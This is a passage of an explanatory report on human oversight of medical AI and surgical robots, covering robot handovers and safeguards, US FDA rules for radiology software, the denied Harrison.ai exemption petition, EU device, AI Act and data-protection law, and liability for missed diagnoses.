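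A more reliable robot may also be harder to supervise. The screening experiments suggest that people miss rare problems more often than common ones, and a surgeon might watch hundreds of uneventful operations before the first serious error. Surgeons who mostly watch could lose some of their skill, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. These surgeons would then have to operate by hand mainly when something had already gone wrong.

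The position of the instruments can also make a handover difficult. In the fourth rabbit, the controller had trouble moving the left arm from the position in which the surgeon handed it over. A safety program stopped the arm before the model could act, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. A surgeon taking over from a robot might face an equally awkward position, with an instrument already gripping tissue.

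Sometimes the controls fail. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a surgeon-controlled robot stalled for 3.7 minutes during a pig's gallbladder operation, until the team restarted the software. A patient bleeding at 100 ml a minute would lose 370 ml in that time unless someone at the table could reach the vessel with ordinary instruments. Taking over therefore requires a trained person beside the patient as well as a stop button.

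Stopping a robot partway through a task can be dangerous too, for example if it has cut halfway through an artery. It is safer to plan handovers for moments when nothing is bleeding and no instrument is pulling on tissue. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends stating, for each automated function, the conditions it needs, how it can fail, the handover plan and who may override it.

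### Safeguards that do not rely on the surgeon noticing

A force limit caps how hard an instrument can push, even if the software has miscalculated the instrument's position. It offers little protection against a cut in the wrong place, because cutting the wrong duct may take no more force than cutting the right one. Force feedback, which Intuitive says European regulators cleared for its da Vinci 5 robot, instead lets the surgeon feel resistance and relies on them to respond.

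A robot can also have "no-fly zones" that its instruments cannot enter, and *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* notes that even level 1 robots may have them. In the liver example, a zone extending 5 mm around the real artery would have prevented the injury. But if the software had drawn the zone from the old scan, the knife would have reached the real artery 1 mm before it reached the zone.

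Automatic stops can prevent some unsafe movements. The rabbit robot could apply current only if the model's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's interlock allowed it. It would also stop if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its pivot point in the abdominal wall. The largest deviation under the model's control was 0.84 mm. But closed jaws can still hold the wrong tissue, and only the operator's interlock, which relies on a person, could have prevented a cut in the wrong place.

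A second measurement can detect such an error if it does not have the same weaknesses as the first. Two models that analyse the same camera image might make the same mistake, but ultrasound can show an artery below the surface. A robot could be programmed to cut only if the overlay and the ultrasound placed the artery within 2 mm of each other. In the liver example they would differ by 6 mm, so the robot would wait and the surgeon would have minutes to find out why.

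### Where automation could help

Machines can be more consistent than people at narrow, repetitive steps. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed sections of bowel together in four live pigs with more consistent stitch spacing and depth than expert surgeons. Uneven stitches can leave gaps that let bowel contents leak, but four animals are too few to show whether the robot reduces leaks.

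In the rabbit experiments, instruments strayed more than 5 mm from their pivot points only while a person was controlling the robot arms remotely. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model took over only after the surgeon had placed the instruments. In laser eye surgery, a more established example, the laser follows a programmed sequence, and having a surgeon guide each pulse by hand would probably make the operation less safe.

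The camera, which an assistant often holds during keyhole surgery, is another good candidate for automation. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that kept the camera on the surgeon's instruments during tests in live pigs. The surgeon could also move the camera by hand. If the robot loses track of the instruments, the surgeon can usually stop and restore the view before harm occurs.

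Supporters also hope that autonomous robots could operate where no expert surgeon is available. That could save lives, but the robots tested on soft tissue so far would still need a surgeon ready to take over. Using a robot with no surgeon nearby might be worth the risk for someone who would die without an operation, but someone who needs a planned gallbladder operation can usually travel to a hospital that has a surgeon.

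## How law draws the line and who answers for errors

What the maker has permission to sell partly determines whether a surgeon must stand ready to take over from a robot, or a radiologist must look at a mammogram. Both US and EU law start from the intended use, the purpose the maker states in its labelling and instructions. If a hospital uses the product differently, it is harder to establish who is responsible for an error.

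### The reader in the US definitions

Most software that looks for disease on radiology images falls into one of four categories in US federal regulations (eCFR).

| Category | What the software does | What the definition excludes | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (892.2070) | Marks places on an image | Replacing a radiologist's review, triage, recommending a diagnosis | Readers perform better with it |
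| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Characterises a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Making the diagnostic or treatment decision | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings | Replacing a clinician's complete review | Readers perform better with it |
| Triage (892.2080) | Alerts clinicians to an urgent scan | Marking a location, removing scans from the queue | Triage works, for example through quicker review |

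None of these categories lets software issue a result on its own. In the US, a company would need a different category to sell a program that, like ChestLink, clears X-rays without a human reading them. IDx-DR also needed a different category, and in 2018 the FDA created one for software that screens photographs of the retina.

The evidence requirements are also written for software used alongside a clinician. Outside triage, the maker has to show that clinicians do better with the detector, not just that it is accurate. A maker can more easily meet the triage requirement without helping patients. In the LungIMPACT trial, reordering the worklist led to quicker reports, the kind of result the rule requires, but patients did not get their diagnoses any sooner.

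These definitions restrict software makers more than hospitals, because the FDA generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. A hospital that stops reading the cases its triage software ranks lowest changes how it uses the software, but not the product or its authorisation.

### When software is not a device

Some medical software escapes device regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

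1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

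A mammography detector fails the first condition even if two radiologists study every image after it has run. That condition concerns what goes into the software, and the software must meet all four conditions, so a later human check cannot make up for failing the first. Measuring a nodule or merely enhancing an image counts as analysis. Even a holiday photograph counts as a medical image if software examines it for a medical purpose.

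The FDA notes that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. The distinction also has a practical basis. If software warns that a patient on the heart drug digoxin has low potassium, the doctor can follow the reasoning by looking up the test result and the guideline. A radiologist can look at the same mammogram as the detector, but can't retrace how it turned several million brightness values into a score of 67.

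A small change in what software does can determine whether device rules apply to it. The FDA does not intend to enforce these rules against software that drafts a summary and a guideline-based recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, provided that a professional reviews and finalises the draft. The rules apply if the software also measures a nodule on the scan. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would have regulated even the first version under its 2022 guidance. He expected the updated guidance to have little effect on software that analyses images directly.

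Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. It therefore treats a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours more strictly than one that estimates longer-term risk from the same data. But the condition requires only that a professional be able to review the advice, so a program can meet it even if every doctor who uses it accepts the advice without reading it.

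Software that sends advice straight to patients does not meet the third condition, so it is a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules if the risk is low. Software that drafts the same advice for a clinician to edit may fall outside the device rules. Utah's waivers for prescribing software lift only state rules, so they do not affect whether software is a device under federal law.

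### A petition to skip premarket review

Before selling a product in any of the four radiology categories, a maker normally has to submit a 510(k), a notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes the radiology model Harrison.Rad, petitioned the FDA to waive this step for some makers.

Under the terms in the FDA's Federal Register notice (2025), a maker with one earlier clearance for detection or diagnosis software could sell further products in those three categories without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage. In return, the maker would monitor its products after sale and see that users were trained. The first Trump administration proposed exempting many of the same devices, but the Biden administration withdrew that proposal in April 2021 (American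 College of Radiology, *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510k Exemption Proposals*).

Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that software looking for more than 100 findings at once could help where X-rays taken at night wait hours for a reader, but the company's US clearances cover only 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033.

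The American College of Radiology (2026) reported serious worries among its members about the petition, without asking the FDA outright to grant or reject it. They feared that hospitals would have to ensure the software was safe without being paid for the work, and that small practices would have to rely on the makers' claims. They also worried that a company might seek clearance for a simple product just to qualify for the exemption for a riskier one. If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted narrower terms, so that experience with flat chest X-rays, for example, would not exempt a detector for three-dimensional CT scans. It also wanted an independent national registry to compare the software's performance between sites. The FDA's existing database depends on complaints, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the report without filing one.

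Harrison.ai wants tests of the software alone to replace studies of readers using it, since clinicians routinely verify the output. The college similarly suggested that these studies may matter less if only people qualified to interpret images unaided can use the software. The evidence on human checks suggests otherwise. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, qualified radiologists became no more accurate on average when they saw the output of software that outperformed most of them, a result that a test of the software alone would not have shown.

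The FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed the petition, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency could not legally grant it (Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*). In August the eCFR still listed no exemption for any of the four categories.

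The FDA refused to accept a radiologist's review as a substitute for testing the devices before sale. When it considers an exemption, the agency asks whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe before it did harm. The petition claimed that radiologists would, because they see the images. The FDA replied that a radiologist often can't tell whether a flag on a mammogram is correct without a biopsy, and that the correct answer may not emerge until after a misdiagnosis. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency also cited the limits of monitoring after sale.

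According to the letter, over several years the FDA put on hold every 510(k) that it later cleared under one product code for such software, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the makers already had a clearance. The FDA sees this as evidence that one clearance does not make a company competent at the next. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* takes it as a sign that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence. The figure fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing how many of the holds uncovered a product that would have harmed patients.

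### European classes and the duty of oversight

EU law is more permissive towards software that decides. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold.

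Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could do, and it does not require a clinician to make that decision. This may help explain why Oxipit and Vara could get certificates for software that clears images without a reader. Automation can still raise a treatment device's class. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems, such as insulin pumps that set the dose from their own glucose readings, in class III.

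The AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI. This includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most detectors fall into this category. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Another article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

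These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028.

### Can monitoring replace the reader?

Suppose a screening programme lets software clear mammograms and employs a team to monitor the clearance rate, audit a sample and switch the software off if something looks wrong. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this satisfies Article 14.

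The permissive reading relies on qualifications in Article 14 itself. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the law allows for systems that act with some independence. The article also has a special rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, under which two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. That rule would add much less if every high-risk output already needed a person's confirmation. A team that can return all images to radiologists also has a way to stop the system.

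The strict reading relies on the power to override, because Article 14 describes a person who can decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or reverse the output. Nobody can do that for a mammogram that nobody has opened. On this view, the team's oversight of the programme does not count as oversight of the individual case of a woman whose cancer was missed.

The permissive reading seems to fit the text better, because the article requires human control of the system but does not mention checking each case. But the article also requires oversight to be effective, and a team that watches only the clearance rate could miss a fault that makes the system overlook cancers. A programme that relied on this reading would need audits large enough to find missed cancers, and people with the authority to act on the findings. A certificate under the device rules does not settle which reading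 is correct, so the question stays open until a court or regulator rules on it.

### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law instead draws the line by whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions, but such a decision can generally use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards.

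A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union made it less safe for a hospital to assume that a doctor's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to a bank. The bank refused the loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the person would have had no remedy against SCHUFA, which had not refused the loan, and might have learned nothing from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

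The same reasoning could apply to a detector. In the German case, the bank almost always refused applicants with low scores. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with scores in the top 1%, so they clearly did not treat the score as the answer. A clinic whose doctors accepted 99% of the software's results would look more like the bank. Its lawyers could reply that the software was usually right and that the doctors agreed with it after studying each image. An acceptance log can't show whether the doctors had done so, but records of whether they caught planted errors and how long they spent on each case might.

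The judgment concerned credit, and how far it applies to medicine is unsettled. A false "normal" result surely affects a woman significantly, but it is less clear that a correct one does.

### The clinician, the hospital and the maker

These rules do not directly determine who pays if a patient is harmed. In the US, a patient who sues a clinician for malpractice has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable colleague would have done, and that this caused the harm. The software's output is evidence about what was reasonable, but following or rejecting its flag does not by itself settle whether a radiologist was negligent.

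A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. It can also be negligent itself, for example by installing a detector without testing it on its own machines, or by giving radiologists four seconds per case.

A claim against the maker usually has to show that the product was defective or came without adequate warnings. US makers can often argue that they warned the doctor, whose job was to use the product with judgement. FDA review gives most makers of detectors only limited protection. Most detectors enter the market through a 510(k), and a 1996 Supreme Court ruling left makers of such devices open to most state-law claims over design and warnings. In 2008 the Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many of these claims.

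The EU is making it easier to bring claims against software makers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A court may presume that a product was defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

### What mock jurors decided

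In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, about 1,300 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but what the AI had done varied. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

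| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag fared much worse than one who had worked without AI. But a radiologist got little or no protection when the AI had made the same mistake.

Information about the software's errors helped the defence in one of the two cases. When participants learned how often the AI's flags were false, the share who sided with the patient after a rejected flag fell from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case. The fall in the lung cancer case was small enough to be due to chance. The participants judged alone from short descriptions, without witnesses, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors, so the percentages would probably differ in court.

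An earlier experiment covered treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they had given standard care, and also if they had followed the AI's advice. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose was therefore judged more favourably for giving standard care but less favourably for rejecting the advice.

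### Following flags and signing for them

Radiologists who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow flags they believe are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, a reader who confirmed 90% of the true flags and rejected 90% of the false ones recalled about 57 women with cancer and 99 without. If fear of a lawsuit led the reader to confirm 95% of the true flags but reject only 70% of the false ones, the programme would recall about 60 women with cancer and 298 without. That is three more women with cancer recalled, along with 199 more false recalls.

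Such caution can benefit patients. This exchange is worthwhile if finding a cancer is worth about 160 needless recalls, as in the earlier calculation, but it would not be if every one of those women went straight to a biopsy, with three times the harm. Fear of a lawsuit also does not make a reader search harder for the seven cancers the software did not flag, since nobody can point to a warning the reader ignored.

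Liability can also give hospitals a reason to keep a human check that no longer works. A hospital that wants the speed of autonomous software without the legal exposure can keep a radiologist to sign the results. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The radiologist takes the blame, although the hospital set the pace and the software's maker set the threshold. California's rule on AI messages creates a similar incentive.

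One remedy is to make whoever controls the decision liable for it. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it, for example by taking out insurance. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has also argued that makers should be liable for an autonomous system's output when doctors use it as authorised. A primary care doctor who sends patients for retinal photographs can't check the diagnosis, and blaming that doctor would not fix the software. The maker sees errors from many sites and can use them to improve it.

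The argument is weaker where the maker and the hospital share control. A maker can't stop a hospital from using a detector on an untested machine or ignoring an alarm. A small company might go bankrupt after one faulty update affected thousands of patients, so the insurance matters as much as the rule. A maker that pays for every missed cancer but for few needless recalls has a reason to lower the threshold, which would make its software flag more healthy women. A contract could make the maker responsible for errors within stated conditions of use and the hospital responsible outside them. Both would then need records of the software version, the threshold, the image quality and what each person saw before the decision.
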